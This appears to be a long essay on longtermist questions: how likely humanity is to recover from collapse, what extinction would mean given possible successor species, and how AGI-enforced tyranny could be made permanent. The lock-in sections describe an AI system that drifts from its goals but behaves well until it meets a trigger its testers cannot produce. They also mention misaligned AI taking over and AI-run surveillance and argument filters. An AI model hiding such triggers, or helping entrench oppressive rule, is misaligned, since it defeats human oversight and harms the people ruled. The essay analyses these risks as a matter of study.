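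Rodriguez considered three hypothetical catastrophes in a world of eight billion people. If half of humanity dies but infrastructure and the climate are unharmed, she thinks it exceedingly unlikely that the survivors would die out within a generation as a direct result. She thinks extinction is very unlikely if 90% die in something like a nuclear war that also cools the climate. If 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 people, she considers extinction fairly unlikely.

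She expects leftover food and supplies to keep some survivors alive for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm or fish. At least a billion people probably practise subsistence farming already. She accepts that some survivors might fail, citing the Franklin expedition, whose hundred or so stranded explorers slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But a population can regrow from as few as 100 to 1,000 people. Roughly ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

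Her optimism depends heavily on survivors being spread out. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is

0.99<sup>800</sup> ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000 instead, with the same odds for each group, the chance rises to 45%.

This assumes that each group survives or dies out independently of the others, and Rodriguez warns that any correlation makes extinction more likely. If a disaster such as a new disease has a 10% chance of killing every group, the risk of extinction is at least 10% however many groups there are. Overall, she guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate.

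### Knowledge, fuel and climate

A few million people could survive for thousands of years without rebuilding an industrial society. Rodriguez expects farming to return quickly wherever the climate allows, because people in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. Ord makes a similar point about civilisation in *The Precipice*, noting that isolated peoples have founded it several times.

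The industrial revolution happened only once, and one case isn't enough to show whether it was a fluke or whether British inventions just spread before anyone else had time to come up with their own. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song China could have industrialised many centuries earlier. Others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture of invention.

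Survivors would have a large advantage over the first inventors because they could take old engines apart and read about how they worked. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts some 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books last longest. Even so, people have lost skills while examples of the work survived. By her account, builders mostly forgot how to make concrete structures until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Small groups are especially likely to lose skills because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a small group has few who surpass them. Rodriguez thinks books would make up for much of this loss, though surgery is hard to learn from a book.

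Industrial countries have also burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez replies that one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. The mine relies on enormous modern machines, so the comparison slightly overstates how much coal survivors could dig. They could also use charcoal, but MacAskill is more worried than Rodriguez about the loss of coal. In *What We Owe the Future* he argues that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, and that leaving accessible coal in the ground would improve its chances.

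Rodriguez drafted her work on rebuilding in 2019 and 2020. When she published it more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably wrong and said she now thought stagnation was somewhat more likely. Her main reason was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

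Civilisation might also collapse repeatedly. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but is much less sure about rebuilding many times. If people have a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, their chance of recovering from seven in a row is below 50%. Bostrom argues that an endless cycle would need an unusual cause that is strong enough to bring down civilisation every time, too weak to kill everyone, and able to recur however much each civilisation learned from the last. His ineradicable discovery might be such a cause, because each new civilisation would regain the same weapon along with its other technology.

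### How likely is recovery?

Rodriguez treats recovery as a race between rebuilding and natural extinction. Her figures fit a simple formula, which holds if each event has a constant chance of happening every year. If survivors would take *R* years on average to rebuild, and natural disasters would take *E* years on average to wipe them out, then

chance of rebuilding first = *E* / (*E* + *R*)

For example, if *E* is 14,000 and *R* is 10,000, the chance is 14/24, or 58%. Her main results are:

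| Time needed to rebuild | If *E* is 14,000 years | If *E* is 870,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| As long as our species took the first time (about 300,000 years) | 4.5% | 74% |
| As long as it took after farming began (about 10,000 years) | 58% | 99% |
| Faster, best guess (100 to 3,700 years) | 81–99% | 99.6–99.99% |
| Faster, pessimistic guess (1,000 to 33,000 years) | 32–93% | 97–99.9% |

Her headline estimate, a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery, uses only the last column. There is good reason to prefer that column. Both extinction rates are upper limits that researchers calculated from how long humans have already survived, and the lower rate uses the much longer record of the whole genus *Homo*. But a few thousand people on a damaged planet might be more fragile than their ancestors. Neither rate includes human-made threats, which would return as the survivors regained technology.

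The faster recovery times come from multiplying several guesses. Rodriguez thinks the combined effect of leftover materials and scarcer natural resources would multiply the speed of recovery by 0.5 to 1.5. Her other factors are 1.1 to 2 for surviving knowledge, 1.1 to 3 for faster population growth, 0.9 to 1 for any cultural aversion to technology, and 5 to 10, the largest, for surviving institutions and values. Together they make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast as development was the first time.

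Rodriguez calls her view about institutions "very speculative". Without the factor for institutions and values, the range is about 0.5 to 9, so rebuilding could be slower than it was the first time. On her pessimistic assumptions, it could then take about 165,000 years, and the chance of rebuilding before extinction would fall to about 84% even at the lower extinction rate.

Ord's best-known estimate puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at very roughly one in six, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). The figure covers both extinction and unrecoverable collapse. For collapse, it combines the chance that civilisation collapses with the chance that it never recovers, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks recovery would be.

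### A rebuilt civilisation could be worse

Rodriguez expects values and institutions to survive because they have often outlasted tools. Many modern norms come from ancient religions, and Western political institutions still resemble early Roman ones. She mainly asks whether surviving values and institutions would speed up industrial recovery, as property rights and the scientific method might. But Roman law upheld slavery along with private property, so survivors could keep institutions that ruin many of their lives along with ones that help them rebuild.

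Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks a collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or be permanent, although nobody can rule out either. He considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. Those systems might be much worse for later progress than today's.

His worry is more serious if abolition was partly luck. Survivors who had lost industry would have to live in farming societies again, perhaps for thousands of years, and slavery probably first became widespread in societies like those. They would have books by both abolitionists and defenders of slavery. On the other hand, a second industrial civilisation might be kinder than the present one. A collapse makes values worse on average only if today's are better than those an industrial civilisation would usually have.

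Population and income figures would not show this kind of damage. Voigtländer and Voth present disputed evidence that the hatred behind the Black Death massacres still affected votes for the Nazis, long after German towns had regained their medieval populations.

Under Greaves's definition, a collapse could be an existential catastrophe even if people would very likely regain their technology. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of rebuilding, but the rebuilt civilisation would have a future only half as good on average. The remaining expected value is 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5% of what it was before, so the loss exceeds her 50% threshold. The figure of one half is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

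### Extinction and who comes next

Extinction is the standard example of permanence because no people would be left to undo it. Invasions, revolts and succession crises have brought down regimes, but all of these require living people. A tyrant must also keep his guards loyal to stay in power, whereas extinction would last without anyone maintaining it. For this reason, some people who doubt that anyone can predictably affect the far future make an exception for preventing extinction. Lowering the risk by one percentage point seems to raise the chance that some civilisation exists in the far future by one point as well.

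In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that this overstates the effect. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would develop intelligence and technology and rebuild civilisation. There would be hundreds of millions of years for this to happen before the Earth became uninhabitable. Even if no such species evolved, or all life on Earth had died, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

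If both chances are exactly 50%, the region stays empty only when both fail, which is 25% of the time. Preventing human extinction would then mostly change who lives here. If the value of humanity's future is 1, and a replacement civilisation would be worth *q* on average, the expected loss from extinction is

1 − 0.75*q*

If replacements are worthless, all the value is lost. If they are as good as humans on average, only a quarter of it is lost, which matches MacAskill's example where preventing extinction is worth 75% less than people usually assume. If they are more than a third better than humans, extinction improves the future in expectation. Anyone who thinks preventing extinction is good for the long run therefore has to believe that the replacements wouldn't be much better than humanity.

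MacAskill's probabilities are easy to doubt. Bostrom also allows that a new intelligent species might evolve, but calls it "very far from certain", and less likely if the catastrophe killed the great apes too. MacAskill himself notes that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. Rodriguez's work strengthens this worry. If people are as hard to wipe out as she thinks, a disaster that killed everyone would probably kill most other large mammals too, unless it was a disease that infects only humans.

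Artificial intelligence could be another exception. MacAskill argues that if AI wiped out humanity, it would probably build its own civilisation and might keep aliens away. He suspects that most of his readers will think such a civilisation worse than a human one. But he sees no strong reason to trust that judgement and yet refuse to judge whether a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China. If he is right, people can reasonably try to predict the long-run effects of events other than extinction.

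Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so a civilisation of intelligent raccoon descendants would seem to count, and the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would then be more like a very long interruption. But he also says that a successor species might lack the qualities people have reason to value. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project whose continuity with the past matters in itself. On that view, no successor species would make up for human extinction, because it would not be continuing human science or music.

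Adams's view could also apply to a people with its own traditions. When longtermists call genocide recoverable for humanity, they rely on other peoples to carry civilisation forward, much as MacAskill thinks other species might after human extinction. To treat only extinction as permanent, they must think either that another civilisation is unlikely to arise, or that it would be a much worse replacement for humanity than one people can be for another.

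## How oppressive rule might be made to last indefinitely

A tyranny, unlike extinction, depends on people who grow old, quarrel, lose wars and change their minds. By the end of the 1940s, two British writers had suggested how a regime might keep these things from ending it.

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis worried about the power of one generation over all later ones. Children have always partly resisted adults' attempts to shape them. Plato wanted the state to raise infants, and Lewis was grateful that real mothers, nurses and children were too stubborn for such schemes to work. But he imagined a generation with an all-powerful state and a reliable science of breeding and conditioning. Such a generation could shape its descendants however it pleased and decide whether they had any wish to rebel.

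In a 1946 essay that Econlib quotes, George Orwell predicted that no "everlasting slave empire" would endure, because slavery was no longer a stable basis for society. Three years later, in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, he described a regime that might prove him wrong. A forbidden book in the novel lists four ways a ruling group can fall: foreign conquest, a revolt by badly governed masses, a strong and discontented middle group, and a loss of the will to rule. The Party guards against each. The three superstates are too evenly matched to conquer one another, and the Party spies on its own members much more than on the poor. It also chooses new members by examination, so it doesn't depend on a dictator's children.

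The economist Bryan Caplan thought an ageless Stalin would probably still be in power, and he looked for real ways such rule could last. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, Caplan (2008) writes that governments such as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's killed more than 100 million civilians but needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. He writes that most of it was an attempt to turn ordinary people into willing servants. If so, a regime with an easier way to make people willing servants could be much less violent and last just as long.

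In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan thinks that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession. To keep up with freer rivals, the regime has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, but what they learn demoralises them. He concludes that the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the main political danger is a move towards world government, which would leave no freer country to compete with or envy.

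80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises Caplan's argument that surveillance, longer lives for leaders and technology that controls behaviour could help oppressive rule last. It adds that better lie detectors could help a regime avoid hiring anyone who isn't a true believer. But it points out that mobile phones make it easier to organise against a government, so new technology won't always favour the rulers.

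### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

In *The Precipice*, Ord groups the dystopias humanity might never escape according to how many of their inhabitants want them. Caplan's world government is an enforced dystopia, which a few people want and impose on everyone else. In another kind, nobody wants the result but nobody can change it alone. For example, each country might have to abandon its protections for workers to avoid losing wars or trade to countries that already have, until conditions are terrible in all of them. In a third kind, most people want the dystopia because they are mistaken, as might happen if the whole world adopted one fundamentalist religion or never noticed some great injustice.

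Slave societies show that these categories can overlap. Most free people in ancient Rome seem to have accepted slavery as normal, while slaves were held in it by force. If such a society had taken over the world, Ord's classification of it would depend partly on whether slaves were a minority.

In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord says a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe even if humanity escapes it. It counts as one if humanity is then much more likely than before to go extinct or collapse rather than fulfil its potential. This could happen if, for instance, a tyranny used up what its successors needed. If all the good futures are still open afterwards, the dystopia was only a dark age.

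### Storing a regime's values

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives the most detailed argument that someone could build a permanent regime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AGI exists and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution with a chosen set of values. They argue that the institution could then pursue those values for at least millions of years, but say little about whether anyone would set one up.

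Their argument begins with the fact that past rulers couldn't leave complete instructions. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about genetic engineering. But a regime's founders could spend years discussing difficult cases with an AGI, which could then judge new ones as the founders would have. If people learn to make working digital copies of human brains, the founders could store copies of their own. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024) suggests that an AI system containing a regime's ideology and aims could manage the succession, which was Caplan's main concern.

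Stored data can decay, but copies can protect it. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of a file, each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in any period, and at the end of every period a program restores all three to whatever the majority says. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same period, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. More copies improve the odds very quickly.

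| Copies | Chance that the majority fails in one period | Average wait until it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 periods |
| 3 | 0.03% | about 3,400 periods |
| 5 | 0.001% | about 100,000 periods |
| 21 | 3 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> periods |

If each period is a year, 21 copies would last on average about two million times the present age of the universe. This depends on regular repairs. After 69 years without them, each copy would be more likely corrupt than intact, and a majority vote would be less reliable than a single copy.

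The calculation also assumes that copies fail independently, but a single meteor could destroy every copy kept in one building. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would therefore spread the copies across the Earth and eventually space, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. They cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. At that rate, humanity would have only a 37% chance of avoiding one for a million years. But the worst asteroid strikes and eruptions do most of their damage by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored fuel through a few years of darkness.

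This is probably the strongest part of the argument. Computers already store data very reliably, but it is harder to get anything to act on that data faithfully.

### Governing without human helpers

A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AGI systems did all of their work, and also grew the food and ran the power stations, people could not stop the regime by refusing to cooperate and would have to attack it.

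The obvious objection is that the alignment problem, how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, was still unsolved in 2026. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will therefore make authoritarian states less secure. Police can't threaten a program into confessing or complying, as they might a dissident.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a lasting regime needs only an easier version of alignment. Its AI systems could be only about as intelligent as people. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant regime could ban faster competitors. Its founders might accept a system that shares most of their values, since the alternative is to trust an endless series of human successors. A government could also test a program thousands of times or reset it, which may be more useful than making threats.

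They add that people probably wouldn't stay in charge of an ordinary, changeable world if alignment went unsolved. Misaligned AI might rule instead if people kept building more capable systems anyway. That is a good reason not to find the objection comforting, but it doesn't show that a human tyrant could ever get the loyal machines the argument requires.

### Would the machines change their minds?

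A system that starts out loyal might not stay loyal. Error correction can keep a stored file intact, but a system that governs a changing world has to learn, and learning could change its goals. People seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which experience keeps altering. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that AGI might be similar.

The economist Robin Hanson presses this objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), noting that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it "rots", by which programmers usually mean that a program stops working properly until somebody updates it to fit changes in the machines and programs around it. An unchanged AGI could become useless in the same way, while one that kept up with the world might no longer pursue its founders' goals.

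The reply is that an institution can stay the same even if its members drift. MacAskill compares it to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote. The institution would keep the original system in storage, start a fresh copy for each important decision, and then shut it down. Systems that had to learn a lot would work under supervisors that had learned less. A fresh copy would need a summary of what had happened since the original was created, and a biased summary could mislead it. To guard against this, the institution could give many copies the same facts in different orders and let them argue.

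Voting would remove random drift for the same reason that it protects files, but it wouldn't help if a discovery or argument changed every copy in the same direction. A drifted system might also escape detection by behaving well until it met an input that its testers couldn't produce. For instance, the trigger could be the prime factors of a particular enormous number, which are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to find. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest extra supervision whenever something unprecedented happens, along with tools that let supervisors inspect a system's internal computations. They think it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate drift, but admit that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of it.

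If all else failed, the institution could ban the lines of thought that cause trouble and, in the extreme case, halt technology and philosophy everywhere. They are most confident about a regime that stays on Earth for millions of years because it could stagnate completely. But a country that stagnates while its rivals advance will probably lose to them, as China, with its examination system, did when it met industrial powers. Stagnation therefore protects a regime from drift only if it has no serious rivals.

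Moral philosophy could in principle have a similar effect. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker eventually finds, a tyrant's AI systems might come to reject tyranny. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that if all serious reflection leads to similar values, only institutions that refuse to reflect could keep other values permanently. They describe how such an institution might use simple AI filters to recognise dangerous arguments and keep them away from the systems in charge.

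MacAskill points out that nobody could make a dictator defend his views or listen to the other side, so a dictator might not need the filters. MacAskill also thinks that people who fight their way to supreme power are more likely than others to be sadists, narcissists or psychopaths. Moral convergence would offer little protection against such a ruler.

### Rebels, rivals and distance

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider whether a regime could afford to assign one AGI to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips, which together probably perform at least as many calculations per second as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person all year would cost about $88,000, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output at the time. But computing has historically become between 6 and 300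 times cheaper per decade. Two decades at the slowest of those rates would reduce the cost to about $20 trillion, and AGI might also make the world much richer.

They doubt that a regime would need to go this far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. If its machines were truly loyal, it could probably allow free speech and even let people change some things by voting. They are most unsure about computer security, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in a world with many.

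All of this assumes a regime that already dominates the world, and Hanson thinks this is where the case for lock-in is weakest. He argues that immortality doesn't make anyone dominant, since bacteria compete all the time even though biologists until recently thought they were immortal. The only route to dominance he finds remotely adequate is a single AI system improving so fast that it overpowers everyone else, which he thinks is unlikely. Holden Karnofsky regards lock-in as a serious possibility, but thinks technology is less likely to remove military competition than any other source of change.

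MacAskill replies that two rival countries could lock in an arrangement together by signing a treaty and building all their military and police machines to enforce it, provided each could check how the other's machines worked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that a country might use AI to make a threat it could never withdraw, such as a promise to retaliate against a nuclear attack even if doing so would badly harm the country itself. These are plausible ways to make a balance of power permanent, but each requires machines that reliably follow their instructions and inspections that can be trusted.

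Competition might also produce a fixed outcome without any treaty. Hanson distinguishes a takeover by one power from a long contest in which the "fittest" values gradually become the most common. If the winners are always those who work hardest and fight best, the world could end up full of people who do little else, which would be Ord's dystopia that nobody wants.

Settlements in space would be hard to govern from one place. A message to the nearest star system and its reply would take more than eight years, and an exchange across the Milky Way would take up to about 200,000. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that settlers wouldn't need orders if each expedition carried its own copies of the original values and the means to correct errors. Expeditions could also carry agreed rules for settling differences when settlements met. This plan depends on the methods for preventing drift from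 the original values, because a settlement that drifted would have thousands of years to arm itself before anyone else found out.

The regime might eventually meet alien civilisations as strong as itself. Hanson expects this to happen in roughly a billion years, so he says "forever" is the wrong word. But a billion years is longer than most complex life on Earth has existed, and no human victim of the regime would notice the difference between that and forever.

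### Immortal rulers and designed subjects

MacAskill describes several other mechanisms, most of which could make values last without one institution ruling the world. The table lists each mechanism, the source of past change it would weaken, and a way change might still happen.

| Mechanism | What it would weaken | How change might still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite lifespans | Ageing and succession | Colleagues can still overthrow an ageless ruler |
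| Designed successors | Generational change and rebellion | The design may not work as intended |
| Self-modification | People changing their own minds | Rulers may not want to fix their own views |
| Territory that is easier to defend than attack | Foreign conquest | Neighbours can still trade, persuade and set an example |
| Technological maturity | Disruption by inventions | People may never run out of inventions |

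Longer lives alone would probably do the least to prolong oppressive rule. In Sandberg's model, an ageless dictator stayed in power only about four years longer on average. MacAskill imagines a stronger version in which Stalin trains an AGI to imitate him closely and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that copies of a person can come into conflict, because people partly want things for themselves. A government of thousands of Stalins might be very unstable if each wanted to be in charge. The regime would be safer with AI systems that aimed only to preserve it, but building them raises the alignment problem again.

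Designing our successors is a modern version of what Lewis feared. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI, so somebody will choose what those beings want. He thinks the rulers of a future dictatorship could create subjects who sincerely approve of them, and would then need no informers or prisons. People are therefore wrong, in his view, to picture most of the population secretly hating the government. He sees a risk in democracies too. If moral progress happens mainly because young people replace their elders, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's values might stop it.

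People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A believer could make himself certain forever that his religion is true, or choose to obey a particular teacher and never stop wanting to. Others might feel pressure to do the same to prove their loyalty. This would matter most if the people who did it also lived and held power for a very long time.

If territory became much easier to defend than to attack, conquest could stop changing who rules. Castles once gave defenders such an advantage, but it ended when cannon improved. MacAskill thinks the advantage might be permanent in space, where the distances between stars could protect even a weak owner. Whoever was strongest or richest when settlement began might then keep most of the universe's resources indefinitely, whether they were allocated by "finders keepers" or by auction. He estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes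 or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to all the galaxies within reach, so the resources could be divided quickly once anyone could capture that energy. Nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend, and his argument depends on their staying easy to defend after every important weapon has been invented.

### Lock-in without a tyrant

A population could also lock itself into false or harmful beliefs without anyone intending it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied how this might happen between chatbots and their users. Companies train language models on what people write and prefer, and people pick up ideas from the models' answers. If each side treats the other as an independent source, both count the same evidence repeatedly.

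In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and reports a belief to the AI, which pools the reports and tells everyone the result. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ<sub>1</sub>, and each person gives the AI's answer a weight λ<sub>2</sub>. A weight of 0.1 means treating a claim as only a tenth as precise as the speaker says it is. When the group's confidence has gone to the AI and back, the recycled part has grown or shrunk by a factor of

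(*N* − 1) λ<sub>1</sub> λ<sub>2</sub>

If the factor is below 1, recycled confidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows by a constant percentage each round trip while new measurements add only a constant amount, so early errors eventually outweigh all later evidence. Over 50 round trips, recycled confidence grows about 117-fold at a factor of 1.1 and falls to about half a per cent of its starting level at 0.9. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of several values. At 0.9 the group's beliefs converged towards the truth, but at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong answer.

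With 100 people and one AI, both weights pass the threshold if they are slightly above 0.1. With 100 million people, weights slightly above 0.0001 would be enough, which makes lock-in look almost unavoidable. But Qiu and colleagues note that people give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, and the researchers don't know how much these would counteract lock-in.

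They then ran a simulation in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an expert authority that secretly got its views from the group. After repeated consultations, opinions on all four subjects converged near one extreme or the other. This is weak evidence about people, because copies of one model played every part, were told how much to trust the authority, and received no new evidence.

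Qiu and colleagues took their real-world data from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They sorted the ideas in people's messages into a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen ideas tended to be on the tree. They focused on ideas about morality, politics and religion.

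The results were mixed. Diversity on these subjects fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, as the feedback theory predicts. A further test followed the most active 1% of users and took account of who they were. All six measures of diversity pointed downwards after new versions arrived, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one narrowly missed (p = 0.07).

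Three dates in one year are little evidence, and something else may have changed around the same time. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary. People may also type more similar things into a chatbot without holding more similar beliefs, for example because they have learned which requests work.

Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that as more people create with the same AI agent, individual work improves but collective diversity falls, and that more varied agents help preserve that diversity. In a word-guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), on average 86% of guesses were different words when people played alone, compared with 58% in mixed groups and 37% in AI-only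 groups. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a similar result for stories, in which AI-only populations lost diversity but mixed populations balanced diversity and creativity better.

None of these experiments comes close to showing that a society can't recover. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity* does cite some sign of persistence, a study in which people's work remained more alike after they stopped using AI. If a feedback loop did trap a whole population, people could escape without facing an army, by trusting the machines less or checking more facts themselves. But they would need a reason to, and in Qiu and colleagues' model everyone becomes steadily more confident of the wrong answer.

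## How to estimate whether a state of society will be permanent

Loyal machines, constant surveillance and designed subjects might each help a tyranny last, but listing these mechanisms doesn't show how long it would last. Caplan (2005) wrote that the deep question about the main totalitarian regimes is whether they were short-lived by nature or by accident. Answering that question for a future regime requires estimating its hazard rate, the chance per year that a state of society that has lasted until now will end.

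Biologists use the same idea to study lifespans. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) describes the hazard as the probability that a typical living individual will soon die. The hazard rises steeply with age in people but is nearly constant in naked mole rats.

If a regime has a constant 1% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting a century is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

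or 37%. Its chance of lasting a millennium is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, which is about 0.004%, or 1 in 23,000. A regime a hundred times safer, with a hazard of 0.01% a year, has a 90% chance of lasting a millennium but still practically no chance of lasting a million years. For even odds of lasting that long, the hazard would have to average about 1 in 1.4 million a year.

### How fast the hazard has to fall

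A regime doesn't have to become invulnerable to have a chance of lasting forever. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, notes that what matters is the total hazard, added up over all future years. If the total grows without limit, the regime is certain to end eventually. If it stays below some limit, the regime might never end. The chance of surviving up to a given time is

e<sup>−*H*</sup>

where *H* is the total hazard up to then and e is about 2.718.

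Suppose a regime is 100 years old and has a 1% chance of collapsing this year. The table shows its prospects if that annual chance stays the same, falls in inverse proportion to the regime's age, or falls in inverse proportion to the square of its age.

| Hazard at age 1,000 | Chance of reaching age 1,000 | Chance of reaching age 1 million | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year (constant) | 0.01% | practically zero | zero |
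| 0.1% a year (proportional) | 10% | 0.01% | zero |
| 0.01% a year (square) | 41% | 37% | 37% |

In *The Lindy effect*, Cook (2012) describes the proportional pattern as the hazard of a Pareto distribution, the kind of thick-tailed distribution he thinks technology lifetimes follow. In this example, the regime has a 50% chance of falling each time its age doubles, so its risk of falling in any given year keeps decreasing, but it still falls eventually.

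### What a regime's age shows

People often assume that something that has lasted a long time will last a long time more. Ord shows that this can be reasonable even if the thing isn't becoming more likely to survive. If nobody knows a regime's chance of ending in a given year, each year it survives is evidence that the chance was low all along.

The average risk of collapse in a mixed group of dictatorships falls as the fragile ones disappear. Suppose half of all new dictatorships have a 10% chance of falling each year and half have a 1% chance, so the average is 5.5%. After 50 years nearly all the fragile ones have fallen, and the average for the survivors is about 1.1%, although no dictatorship has become more secure. Sandberg's finding that new dictators are in the most danger may partly reflect this sorting, as well as dictators getting rid of their rivals over time.

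For an observer who knows only a thing's age, Ord builds on a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814. In its simplest form, something that has lasted *t* years has a chance of

*t* / (*t* + *x*)

of lasting another *x* years. The Kim family had ruled North Korea for 76 years when 80,000 Hours wrote about stable totalitarianism. By this rule, its rule then had a 50% chance of lasting another 76 years, a 7% chance of lasting another thousand, and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting another million.

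The rule would have done badly on slavery. If slavery was 5,000 years old in 1700, the rule would have given it a 94% chance of lasting another 300 years. One failure at those odds doesn't refute the rule, but it shows that age is a poor guide when the causes of survival are changing. Better information can also make age almost irrelevant. Ord points out that someone who has seen statistics on millions of human deaths learns very little from one more person surviving to a certain age.

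Ord adds that the effect eventually fades if the hazard is certain to stay above some minimum, however small. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson predicts that any regime will face alien rivals in roughly a billion years. If he is right, those rivals would provide such a minimum.

### Lock-in escape velocity

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives a reason to expect a regime's real hazard, its chance of ending in a given year, to fall over time. He imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks somebody could probably achieve it already, before the technology for permanent rule exists.

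He doesn't say how likely the leaders are to fail in each period. If the chance is 5% every time, 17 periods cover

10 × (2<sup>17</sup> − 1) = 1,310,710 years

and the chance of surviving them all is 0.95<sup>17</sup>, or 42%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the chance of failure also halves each time, from 5% to 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on.

| Periods | Years covered | Survival if each period has a 5% chance of failure | Survival if the chance of failure halves each time |
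|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 310 | 77% | 91% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 42% | 90% |
| 37 | 1.4 trillion | 15% | 90% |
| No end | – | zero | 90% |

If a regime has a constant 5% chance of falling in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before, the regime will certainly fall at some point, yet its average lifetime is infinite. Each period is 0.95 times as likely to be completed as the previous one but lasts twice as long, so it adds 1.9 times as much to the average. A longtermist who multiplied harm per year by expected duration would therefore calculate infinite harm from a regime that is sure to end. Real limits, such as the supply of usable energy, would make the average finite, but a very small chance of enormous duration could still account for most of it.

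The results also depend heavily on the invented 5%. The regime's chance of surviving all 17 periods is 84% if its chance of failure per period is 1%, and about 2% if its chance of failure is 20%.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain why a regime might be able to start this process with little initial effort. It could secure a few decades of stability first and extend that later, so it wouldn't need all the technology at the outset, and its leaders wouldn't have to agree immediately on what to lock in. They might also want some stability just to survive. If AGI made wars and shifts of power happen much faster, even rulers who only hoped to stay safe for their own lifetimes would have to make society far more stable than it is now.

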